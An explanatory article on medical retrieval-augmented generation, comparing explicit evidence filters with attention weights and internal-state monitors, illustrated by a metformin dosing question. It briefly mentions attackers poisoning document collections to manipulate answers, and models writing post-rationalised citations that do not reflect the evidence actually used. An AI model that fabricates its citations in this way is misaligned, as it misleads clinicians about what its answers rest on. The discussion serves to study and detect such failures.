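# Explicit evidence filtering and interpretability in medical retrieval-augmented generation

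## Medical question answering with retrieved evidence, and the argument for a separate filter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection, such as part of a guideline or a drug label. Without those passages, the model answers from parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training and can recall. Medical researchers have taken up the method quickly. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, counted 157 studies that evaluated such a system for health care between January 2024 and May 2026. More than half dealt with clinical question answering, and only 17 reached a workflow pilot, a prospective study or real deployment.

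Retrieved text usually mixes passages that contain what the answer needs with distractors, which are irrelevant or misleading passages that are likely to influence the answer anyway. Many systems don't separate the two before the model starts writing. The model weights the passages implicitly as it writes, which leaves no separate record of the selection. Some researchers want to add an explicit evidence filter between the retriever and the model that keeps or discards each passage and logs the decision. They hope this will produce better answers that clinicians can also inspect. Making answers inspectable is the harder goal, because a list of the passages given to the model doesn't explain how it used them to reach the answer.

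### From collection to citation

The builders of a RAG system start by gathering a collection of textbooks, guidelines, drug labels or journal abstracts and cutting it into passages, each from one sentence to a few paragraphs long. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Clinical Tasks*, Manathunga and Hettigoda (2023) split 18 medical textbooks into chunks of at most 3,000 characters, with an overlap of 1,000 between neighbours. They then turned each chunk into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together.

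When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too, ranks the passages by how well they match, and passes on the top few, a number the builders usually fix in advance. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the question and the passages in one prompt. Many systems also instruct it to add citations, so that a reader can trace a statement in the answer back to a passage.

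Medicine wanted retrieval partly because medical knowledge goes out of date. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, point to an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Replacing a document in a collection is far easier than retraining a model. The other reason is accountability. Clinicians routinely look things up in sources they trust, especially when the stakes are high, while a model without retrieval can produce references that nobody can verify. Manathunga and Hettigoda made both points in 2023. They argued that the knowledge in a model's weights is hard to update or prove correct, whereas an explicit knowledge base lets people examine where an answer came from. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a general survey of RAG, calls justification and auditability "non-negotiable"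 in health care.

### One question, five passages

Suppose a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has taken metformin for years. Her latest blood test shows a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, which gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of about 38. This is how much blood her kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. In people taking metformin, poor kidney function can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Her doctor asks a RAG system whether she should stop the drug.

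The correct answer changed in 2016. The old label, as The Medical Letter records, ruled out metformin for women with a creatinine of 1.4 or more, so she would have had to stop. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), then reviewed the literature, concluded that some patients with moderately impaired kidneys can take metformin safely, and moved the label from creatinine to eGFR. Now imagine that the retriever returns these five passages:

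| Passage | Content | Does the answer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing below 45 | If eGFR falls below 45 in a patient on metformin, assess the benefits and risks of continuing | Yes |
| Stopping below 30 | If eGFR falls below 30, discontinue metformin | Yes |
| Starting at 30 to 45 | Do not start metformin in this range, as a rule | No, she already takes it |
| Contrast imaging | At an eGFR of 30 to 60, stop metformin at or before a scan with iodinated contrast | No, she has no scan planned |
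| Old creatinine limit | No metformin for women at 1.4 mg/dL or above | No, the 2016 label replaced it |

A good answer is that she need not stop automatically. Her doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing, and stop the drug if her eGFR drops below 30.

All five passages are about metformin and kidneys. The three distractors all come from genuine labelling, and each points towards "no metformin". A similarity-based retriever has little basis for telling the useful passages from the distractors, since the drug is the same and the number ranges overlap. Sorting by date would remove only the old limit. Two useful passages in five is also a high proportion for a real system, given that Kim and colleagues found only 21.8% of the top 16 passages relevant.

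Without a filter, the generator receives all five passages and selects among them through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier text as it computes each next word. Information from all five can mix across layers, and no step removes the rule about starting treatment. If the answer is "stop metformin", the doctor cannot tell whether it came from the old limit, the rule for new patients or the scan rule. The same model writes any citations in the answer, so they may not show which passage led to it.

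The filter is a separate component that takes the question and the five passages and marks each passage "keep" or "discard". Only the kept passages go into the generator's prompt. If the filter works, the log has two passages marked "keep" and three marked "discard". If it wrongly keeps the old creatinine limit, the doctor can see that in the log. If it wrongly discards the instruction to stop below 30, the doctor can see the error only if the log also includes the discarded text.

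### Relevance, support and faithfulness

People use several terms for the link between a passage and an answer, and often confuse them. A passage is relevant if it contains information that an adequate answer needs. To measure relevance, Kim and colleagues derived must-have statements from expert answers, each stating a single essential fact. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained information that at least one of these statements required. For the metformin question, the must-have statements would be that treatment should be reassessed below 45 and stopped below 30.

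Support is whether a passage backs a particular statement in the answer. Suppose the system answers that the patient must stop because her creatinine is above 1.4. The passage with the old limit fully supports that statement, but the advice is out of date and the passage is irrelevant to a correct answer.

Faithfulness is whether the evidence shown actually influenced the answer. Suppose the system gives the correct answer and cites the two correct passages. The 2016 rule has been public for a decade, so a large model has very probably seen it in training. The model may have produced the rule from parametric memory and then added citations to fit, which makes them post-rationalised. One test is a counterfactual edit, in which the 30 in the passage is changed to 25 and the question is asked again. If the new answer still contains 30, that is decent evidence that the number came from memory.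 The original answer is fully supported either way, because support depends only on comparing the answer with the cited passages.

Many RAG tools and papers say "faithfulness" when they measure support, so readers have to check what each one means by it. The review by Zhao and colleagues is typical. It defines "grounding and faithfulness evaluation" as assessing whether retrieved evidence supports the generated answers, claims or citations, and whether the output stays within that evidence. The second part covers unsupported additions, not whether the evidence influenced the output, so a memorised fact passes if it also appears in the passage.

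Even on this definition, only 41 of the 157 studies (26.1%) carried out such a check, and 47 (29.9%) evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer. A high "faithfulness" score in a medical RAG paper therefore usually means that some passage supports the answer. That is useful, particularly to someone checking a dose, but it is very weak evidence about what caused the model to give that answer.

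### Which texts went in, and how the answer came out

The word "interpretability" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean knowing which texts entered the system and which of them reached the generator. This is interpretability of the pipeline, and a complete log provides it. It can also mean knowing how the generator computed its answer from those texts, which is interpretability of the model. For the metformin question, a log could contain the query, the five passages, the filter's five decisions and the final answer without explaining to the doctor why the model wrote "reassess" instead of "stop".

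*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024) comes close to making this distinction. It says that RAG can add transparency by providing evidence, but that matching parts of a response to pieces of retrieved text takes manual inspection. Even then, how the model generated the response remains hard to understand. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* adds that RAG systems can still behave opaquely when the model overrides retrieved facts. In that case, an accurate log would still mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of the answer.

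An evidence filter makes the pipeline more interpretable. Whether it also makes the model more interpretable depends on further claims, and the filter's advocates do not always distinguish the two.

### Who argues for the filter

In *Ranking Free RAG*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for a separate filter. They object that standard systems rank passages by opaque similarity scores and cut the list at an arbitrary length, without giving a reason for choosing one passage over another. They argue that people in law or health care need that reason, and that it also matters for security. An attacker can plant poisoned documents in a collection to manipulate the answers, and an organisation that does not know why its system selected a passage cannot audit whether someone has subverted the selection.

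METEORA has a language model write rationales, which are short descriptions of what useful evidence would look like. The system uses these rationales to select passages, and a second model uses them again to remove suspect text. In a human evaluation, the system scored 3.64 out of 5 for confidence and reached 86% agreement with the ground truth. Health care is one of the motivating cases, but the worked examples concern a merger agreement and a privacy question.

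METEORA's method only partly supports the paper's claim to transparency. Given a new question, the model writes its rationales from the question alone, and the software then pairs each rationale with the passage whose vector is nearest. The rationales show a reader what the system was looking for, but the choice of passage still depends on a similarity score, which the paper objects to in other systems.

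HyKGE, a system from Peking University, links filtering to interpretability in medicine. It retrieves chains of linked facts, rather than passages, from a knowledge graph, which is a network of medical entities and the relations between them. Given a question about medicine for reflux after meals, a language model first drafts an answer, which might mention stomach acid and proton pump inhibitors. The system looks up the medical terms from the question and the draft in the graph and collects the chains that connect them. It then splits the question and the draft into fragments, ranks the chains by their relevance to these fragments, and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

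Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first proposed the system in *Think and Retrieval* as a way to enhance medical language models with a knowledge graph. In the published version, *HyKGE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the ranking step as a way to filter out noise while keeping the retrieved knowledge relevant and varied, and they claim superiority in "accuracy and explainability". They tested the system on two sets of Chinese medical multiple-choice questions and one set of open-ended ones. A short list of relevant chains is certainly easier to read than a long mixed one. But a correct multiple-choice answer does not show whether the chains the filter kept shaped that answer, so multiple-choice accuracy is not a substitute for an explanation.

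Other medical papers support parts of this idea. *META-RAG* (2025) borrows from meta-analysis, the pooling of results across studies. It uses language models to judge how reliable each article is and filters out inconsistent ones, partly to make evidence selection less subjective. *ClinicBot* (2026) objects that medical RAG systems typically "treat all retrieved evidence equally", and argues for evidence that is organised by grade and fully traceable.

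Some good reasons to remove distractors apply equally whether or not anyone inspects the filter's log. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) warns that misleading or conflicting sources can degrade a model's performance, and Manathunga and Hettigoda saw a single unrelated word in the context lead a model to an entirely wrong answer.

### The argument as five premises

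To get from "the system has a filter" to "a clinician can see what the answer rests on and catch its mistakes", one needs roughly the following:

1. People cannot reliably read the selection that happens inside the model.
2. People can read a filter's decisions.
3. Text that the filter discards cannot affect the answer.
4. The answer rests on the text that the filter kept.
5. People can find errors by reading the record.

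The motive for a separate filter is the claim that we can't read how a model selects evidence internally. If attention weights reliably showed that the model had disregarded the old creatinine limit, a filter might still improve answers, but there would be less need for it to explain them.

People can read a filter's decision to "keep" or "discard" evidence without being able to tell why the filter made it, since many filters are themselves neural networks.

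Filtering out a passage may not keep its content from affecting the answer. The generator never receives the discarded passage about contrast imaging, but the same rule may already be stored in its parameters, which the filter does not change.

The claim that the answer rests on the passages the filter kept does not follow from the previous claim, although it sounds like the same claim reversed and is therefore the easiest to take for granted. If the filter removes three of the five metformin passages, the generator still has the other two and what it learned in training. It could write a correct and fully supported answer without using either passage.

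The last premise is about what people do, so no property of the software can establish it. A doctor with a few minutes per patient would have to open the log, read down to the discarded passages, and notice the instruction to stop below 30 among them.

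## How a model selects evidence without a filter, and what its attention reveals

The case for a separate filter rests on the premise that people cannot reliably tell how a model selects evidence internally. For every word of the answer, the model computes attention weights over all the text in its prompt, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print them. These weights look like a selection of evidence, but whether they show which passages mattered depends on how the model uses them.

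### Attention step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. Attention happens in units called heads. When the model computes the next token, each head turns the vector at the current position into a query, *q*, which works like a search request. The head also turns the vector of every token so far into a key, *k*, and a value, *v*. It compares the key with the query, and the value is the content it can pass on.

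The comparison is a dot product, a number that is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The head divides it by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors, to keep the scores in a workable range. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights, *α*, that add up to 1. The head's output, *o*, is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

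$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Suppose the metformin question comes with only two passages, the current advice on continuing below 45 and the old creatinine limit. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each passage as one token, and each value as one number for how hard the passage pushes the answer towards "stop". If the current advice scores 0.85 and the old limit scores 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. Let their values be 0.1 and 2:

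| Passage | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing below 45 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Old creatinine limit | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 |

The output is 0.67, and about 90% of it comes from the old limit. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the model relied mostly on the current advice. Real values are long vectors, but they present the same problem because a weight doesn't measure the size or direction of the value it multiplies.

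The formula also can't exclude a distractor completely, because exponentials are always positive and every weight therefore stays above zero. Since the weights must add up to 1, a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. In trained models it often goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink.

### Why the weights in one layer are not a selection

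The example had one attention head, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token it writes. Some heads follow grammar or position more than meaning, and a reader can't tell from the weights alone which heads to trust.

The layers also mix information from different parts of the text. At first, the vector for the "30" in the rule about stopping treatment represents little more than that number. Attention then adds information from passages earlier in the prompt, so after a few layers the vector may also contain some information about the old creatinine limit. A later head that puts a high weight on this position uses the combined information, although a highlighted printout would show only the "30".

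Attention is also only half of each layer. The other half is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and stores much of what the model learned in training. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, write the state *x* of a token after layer *l* as a running total:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + v_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} + v_{\text{ffn}}^{(l)}$$

Some interpretability studies treat the attention update as information from the prompt and the feed-forward update as information stored in the model's parameters. If the answer says to stop metformin when eGFR falls below 30, that number may have come through either update or both, and the attention weights describe only the first. The division is also rough, because attention in later layers moves information that earlier feed-forward networks added.

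### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the 2010s, researchers often displayed attention weights as coloured highlights over a text and presented them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their models were far simpler than today's generators. In most, a recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer combined the results into a prediction. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to recognise diabetes and one to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

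If attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also matter by other measures, such as how much the output changes when a word is deleted. One study found that the agreement was mostly weak. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means identical rankings, the average correlation between attention and the effect of deletion ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. It rose sharply when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that handled each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement, because it lets every word influence every position. Modern generators also mix information between words in this way.

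Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to produce different predictions, but shuffling the weights at random often changed the predictions little. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and frequently found them. For one hostile film review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same score. For patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telltale words in the summary determined it. As a more transparent option, Jain and Wallace pointed to models that explicitly select a subset of the input, which is similar to using an evidence filter.

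Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, detached from the network that had learned to produce them, so it was possible that no trained model would ever compute such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

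They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. This made almost no difference on two news-sorting tasks, so shuffling the weights there could not prove anything. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained the same model from eight different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably between runs, which made the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found look less remarkable.

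Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On diabetes it matched the original F1 of 0.775 with clearly different weights, so a model can reach the same answers with other attention. But such weights were usually less informative. When they imposed the original weights on a simple model that saw each word in isolation, it scored 0.753 on diabetes, compared with 0.503 using weights from a copy whose attention differed more from the original's. On anaemia the two scores were almost the same, at 0.931 and 0.932.

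Attention in these models had therefore learned something about which words matter, although the models could have reached the same predictions in other ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

Later papers mostly left the debate over attention as explanation unresolved. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why attention should be used to rank inputs by importance when saliency methods exist for that purpose. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in interpreting attention weights, but allows that they can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of the data. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) does not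 expect the debate to be resolved soon.

These results leave the question open for RAG. The 2019 experiments used small networks with one attention layer, mostly to classify texts. A large generator mixes information from different tokens over dozens of layers, which should make any single weight harder to interpret, but it also produces far more weights to average.

### Citations recovered from attention

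Averaging attention weights seems to help a great deal. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinTrace, a tool that derives citations from the attention a model already computes while writing a clinical summary. For each summary token, ClinTrace averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, adds them up within each source sentence, and assigns the token to the sentence with the highest total. It cites a source sentence if enough tokens in a summary sentence are assigned to it.

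They tested it on 1,603 radiology reports and 1,405 text-only conversations between doctors and patients, using the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B and the medically trained HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The scores below are F1, in per cent, for matching a reference set of source sentences:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, radiology | Qwen3-8B, dialogue | HuatuoGPT, radiology | HuatuoGPT, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
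| Averaged attention | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Citations the model writes when asked | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| Text similarity (better of two) | 34.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Random | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

Yan and colleagues report "over 90%" for both tasks, but only the medical model reached that on dialogues. The result is still striking, especially compared with the models' own written citations, which were barely better than chance. Anyone checking a summary could use a tool like this to find the right line in the source.

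Some of the lead probably comes from weak baselines. One of the two similarity baselines used the model's own input embeddings, and the other used CLIP, which was designed to match images with captions. In a separate test of detecting unsupported sentences, Yan and colleagues included a dedicated sentence-similarity model, which matched attention on one generator and beat it on the other.

The reference set is a more serious limitation. To build it, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each finished summary sentence and named the source sentences behind it. A high F1 therefore means that attention lands on text with matching content, which is closer to support than to faithfulness. Yan and colleagues call the method "correlational, not causal". Showing that a passage influenced the output requires an intervention, such as deleting the passage or overwriting activations inside the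 model. Summarisation is also an easier case than the metformin question, because nearly everything in a good summary should come from the one document in the prompt. When a model answers a doctor's question, the prompt contains competing passages, and the model can produce a complete answer from parametric memory alone.

ClinTrace also scores how strongly each summary sentence's attention concentrates on particular source sentences, on the theory that diffuse attention indicates made-up content. In its summary of one conversation about a skin condition, Qwen3-8B added that the condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which neither the doctor nor the patient had mentioned. That sentence scored 0.016, while one that repeated the patient's own statements scored 0.027. But in a radiology summary, the bare heading "IMPRESSION:" scored 0.034, while an accurate sentence about the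 heart scored 0.023.

How well the score works depends heavily on the model. Such detectors are commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspect than a random good one, so 0.5 is guesswork. ClinTrace reached an AUROC of 0.767 with HuatuoGPT but only 0.586 with Qwen3-8B when detecting sentences without full support. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of supported ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to HuatuoGPT's medical training, but the two models also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so this one comparison cannot isolate the cause.

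Attention is also somewhat related to evidence quality when a model answers questions. Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that received paths of linked facts from a knowledge graph. In a layer just above the middle of the network, paths that contained the correct answer got more attention on average than paths that did not. Based on this pattern, they used attention as a first, coarse filter, then used a language model to filter the remaining paths more finely.

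The model gave more attention to the correct paths on average, but it may still have favored incorrect ones for many individual questions, and incorrect paths still harmed some of its answers. For 16.89% of the questions, the same model answered better with no retrieved paths. The pattern may not carry over to a medical system, because the questions were general and the model had been fine-tuned for this kind of task.

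### Monitors that read internal states

Other researchers look beyond attention weights to the vectors that the layers produce. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, compare the state of the model as it answers with the retrieved evidence. Their monitor takes the vectors of the most distinctive words in the answer from one layer around the middle of the network, and averages them into a single vector *a*. A separate text encoder turns the evidence into another vector, and a linear map fits this to the same space, which gives *e*. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance between the two:

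$$D = \sqrt{(a - e)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a - e)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how the differences normally vary, so a deviation in an unusual direction increases *D* more than an equally long one in a common direction. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the answer. In one example, the answer was that a therapy reduces mortality. The distance was 3.2 with evidence that agreed and 7.8 with evidence that the therapy had no effect, against a threshold of about 5.4.

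On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B and added less than a millisecond. GPT-4o, judging the same answers, reached 0.948 but took more than five seconds. The monitor's AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the evidence was on topic but incomplete, as tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The metformin distractors are also on topic, so this weakness matters for medicine.

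Yu and colleagues call their target faithfulness, but they test whether the evidence supports the answer. They made most of their bad examples by swapping in evidence that contradicts the answer, then checked whether the monitor detected the mismatch. The evidence vector comes from a separate encoder, so a short distance to it cannot show that the generator used the passage.

To extract the signal, Yu and colleagues fitted the linear map, the matrix and the threshold on 200 labelled examples and chose a different layer for each model family. Without the fitted map, the AUROC dropped to 0.648. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the monitor cannot be used directly on a closed model. They suggest running a smaller open model in its place. This could check whether the answer and the evidence agree, but the smaller model's internal states would not show how the closed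 model reached its answer.

Dassen and colleagues aim at something narrower, and closer to what a doctor would want to know, namely whether a citation points to a document that backs the claim. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, and recorded the internal state at the moment each model wrote a citation number. FACTUM, their detector, combines four measurements:

- how closely the state at the citation resembles the source text the model attended to
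- how much attention goes to the attention sink
- how large the feed-forward update is
- whether the attention and feed-forward updates point in the same direction

Its best AUROC was 0.737, on the 8-billion-parameter model. That version caught 69% of the bad citations. A third of the citations it flagged were bad, compared with about a fifth of all citations, so a flag is informative, but a clinician who checked every flagged citation would find nothing wrong with most of them.

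FACTUM found that, in both models, correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates than incorrect ones. This is surprising if good citations are expected to come from close reading and bad ones from heavy use of memory. Dassen and colleagues take the result to mean that memory corroborates what the model reads. That is plausible, but the size of an update does not reveal its content, and feed-forward networks do more than recall facts.

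The other signs were less stable. In the 3-billion-parameter model, correct citations were associated with agreement between reading and recall. In the larger model, the best classifier associated them with less agreement, while two other classifiers associated them with more. Even resemblance to the attended source text, the most intuitive sign of a grounded citation, had no consistent association with correct citations in the larger model. Someone who learned to interpret these measurements on one model could easily misread them on another.

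### How far people can read the selection

A complete account of how a model computes its answers would make such indirect signs unnecessary, but none seems close. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but has moved over the past year towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, which Lindsey considers more urgent now because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

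Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, which proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If so, understanding how a model selects evidence looks more feasible, but researchers would still have to work out from what the neurons respond to why one answer said "reassess" and not "stop".

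People can therefore partly read a model's internal selection if they have access to its internals and have checked the method on labelled examples for that model, so the premise that they cannot is too strong. A hospital that runs its own open model could do this with some effort. A hospital that uses a closed model through the developer's interface usually could not, and would have to rely on what the developer chose to disclose. Even with access, the result is at best an estimate with a known error rate, and it usually estimates whether a passage supports the answer. A log is enough to show which passages entered the prompt, so that question needs no estimate.

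## How an explicit evidence filter works

An explicit filter makes its decisions before the generator starts writing, so a log can record them exactly. Most filters score each retrieved passage, then use a rule to turn the scores into "keep" or "discard". The designs differ mainly in what the score measures, which determines what a doctor can learn from the log.

### Scores, thresholds and the log

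For a question *q* and a passage *d*, the filter computes a score *s(q, d)*, which should be higher for more useful passages. With a threshold *τ*, the filter keeps this set *K* out of the retrieved passages *D*:

$$K = \{\, d \in D : s(q, d) \ge \tau \,\}$$

A yes-or-no filter is the same scheme with scores of 1 and 0. Some systems instead use a top-*k* rule, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages even when their scores are low and the retriever found nothing useful. A threshold can leave *K* empty, so the builders must decide whether the generator should then decline to answer or rely on parametric memory.

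A useful log entry contains the passage's text, source, version and score, along with the threshold and the filter's decision. It should also include the filter's version, since an update may change a passage's score.

Suppose a filter gives the five metformin passages the scores below. Selection precision is the share of kept passages that are relevant, and selection recall is the share of relevant passages that the filter keeps.

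| Passage | Relevant? | Score | τ = 0.40 | τ = 0.60 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing below 45 | Yes | 0.91 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Starting at 30 to 45 | No | 0.78 | keep | keep | keep | discard |
| Old creatinine limit | No | 0.70 | keep | keep | discard | discard |
| Stopping below 30 | Yes | 0.62 | keep | keep | discard | discard |
| Contrast imaging | No | 0.45 | keep | discard | discard | discard |
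| **Precision** | | | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **Recall** | | | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the generator receives both relevant passages, along with two distractors that point towards "no metformin". At 0.85, the filter removes the distractors but also removes the instruction to stop below 30. No threshold keeps only the two relevant passages, because those two distractors score higher than one of them. Changing the threshold only moves the cutoff within the ranking, so correcting the order requires better scores.

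For a question about drug safety, omitting a limit is arguably worse than including an extra distractor, which favours a low threshold. But a low threshold lets more distractors through, and the generator then has to ignore them.

A stricter filter removes more text but can also lose many relevant snippets. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on a general, non-medical collection, scoring each snippet by its similarity to the question. A threshold of 0.50 removed 35% of the text and kept 76% of the relevant snippets. Raising it to 0.60 removed 69% of the text but kept only 43% of the relevant snippets. At the lower threshold, recall varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

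They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that scores a set of snippets known to be relevant and sets the threshold so that the desired share passes. With 99 such snippets and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-highest score. A new relevant snippet then has at least a 90% chance of passing, provided it comes from the same kind of data. At this target, the filter removed 35% of the text when it used similarity scores and 58% when it used relevance ratings from GPT-4o, while a measure of factual answer quality rose from 0.69 to 0.70.

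The guarantee holds on average across many snippets, so the filter could still discard everything relevant to one patient's question. It also depends on the labels, which here came from another language model, and a tenth of which were checked by hand. A hospital that calibrated its threshold on diabetes questions could not assume that the 90% guarantee would hold for oncology questions.

### Asking a language model whether a passage is relevant

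The simplest filter is a prompt that asks a language model for a yes or no. *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Chen, 2023) describes an early medical version. The system retrieved 32 passages from medical textbooks, and GPT-3.5 discarded the irrelevant ones. The system then cut the remaining passages into segments of up to 80 words, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each segment was useful. It filtered twice because textbook passages are long and dense, and often only a few sentences matter for a given question. Adding both filters to the basic retriever raised accuracy on US medical licensing questions from 58.6% to 63.9%.

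In the filter's log, "keep" means that a language model answered yes when asked whether the passage was relevant. A doctor can check that answer by reading the passage, without knowing anything about the model.

However, the model may say yes to passages that don't help. In *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, whether passages helped to answer general-knowledge questions that it could not answer alone. Half of the passages helped, and the model recognised 97% of those. But only 53% of the passages it called helpful were, because it accepted nearly all of them. Stronger models do better, and builders can train a filter on relevance judgements by medical experts, as Kim and colleagues did.

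A model can correctly answer yes for the wrong reason. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models and people often marked different parts of relevant documents as useful. A filter might keep the passage on continuing metformin because it mentions the drug and the number 45, and the log would look the same as if the model had recognised that the patient already takes metformin.

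### Training on what makes the generator more confident

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers derive labels from a passage's effect on the generator. RAG², a medical system by Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, does this with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a text. For a text of *L* tokens, where *P* is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it, perplexity is:

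$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. At a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means the model is more confident.

To create training labels, Sohn and colleagues had the generator answer exam questions with and without a retrieved passage. Their starting point was a simple rule, also used in earlier work, that a passage is helpful if the model answers correctly with it and incorrectly without it. This rule says little about a passage that leaves the correctness of the answer unchanged. They therefore also measured how far the passage lowered the perplexity of the model's rationale, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer:

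$$\Delta\text{PPL} = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x, d) \ge \tau$$

They set *τ* so that only the largest 25% of these drops counted. Suppose that this cut-off is 1.5, and that the generator's rationale for the metformin question has a perplexity of 4.0 without any passage:

| Passage added | Perplexity with it | Drop | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing below 45 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
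| Stopping below 30 | 3.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Old creatinine limit | 2.3 | 1.7 | Yes |

The rule on stopping does not pass the filter because, in this example, the model has already learned it well. The old limit passes because it gives the model a clear rule to apply, and the model writes with confidence that the patient must stop. Checking the answer against the exam key during training could catch this error, but measuring confidence alone could not. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that lower perplexity does not reliably mean higher accuracy, so they added a threshold.

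The filter is Flan-T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model trained on these labels and small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. When a doctor asks a question, the model reads the question and one passage and predicts whether the passage would help, without computing the perplexity differences. "Keep" therefore means that the passage resembles ones that helped a particular generator or made it more confident. A doctor can't check this by reading the passage, and the prediction may not hold for a different generator.

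The filter improved accuracy in tests. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B received at most one passage per question, so the filter could only keep or discard that passage. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, accuracy was 55.3% with the unfiltered passage and 58.6% with the filter. The model scored 57.7% without any retrieval, so most of the improvement came from removing passages that had lowered accuracy. Prompting GPT-4o to act as the filter gave 58.5%, so the perplexity labels mainly made the filter cheaper rather than more accurate.

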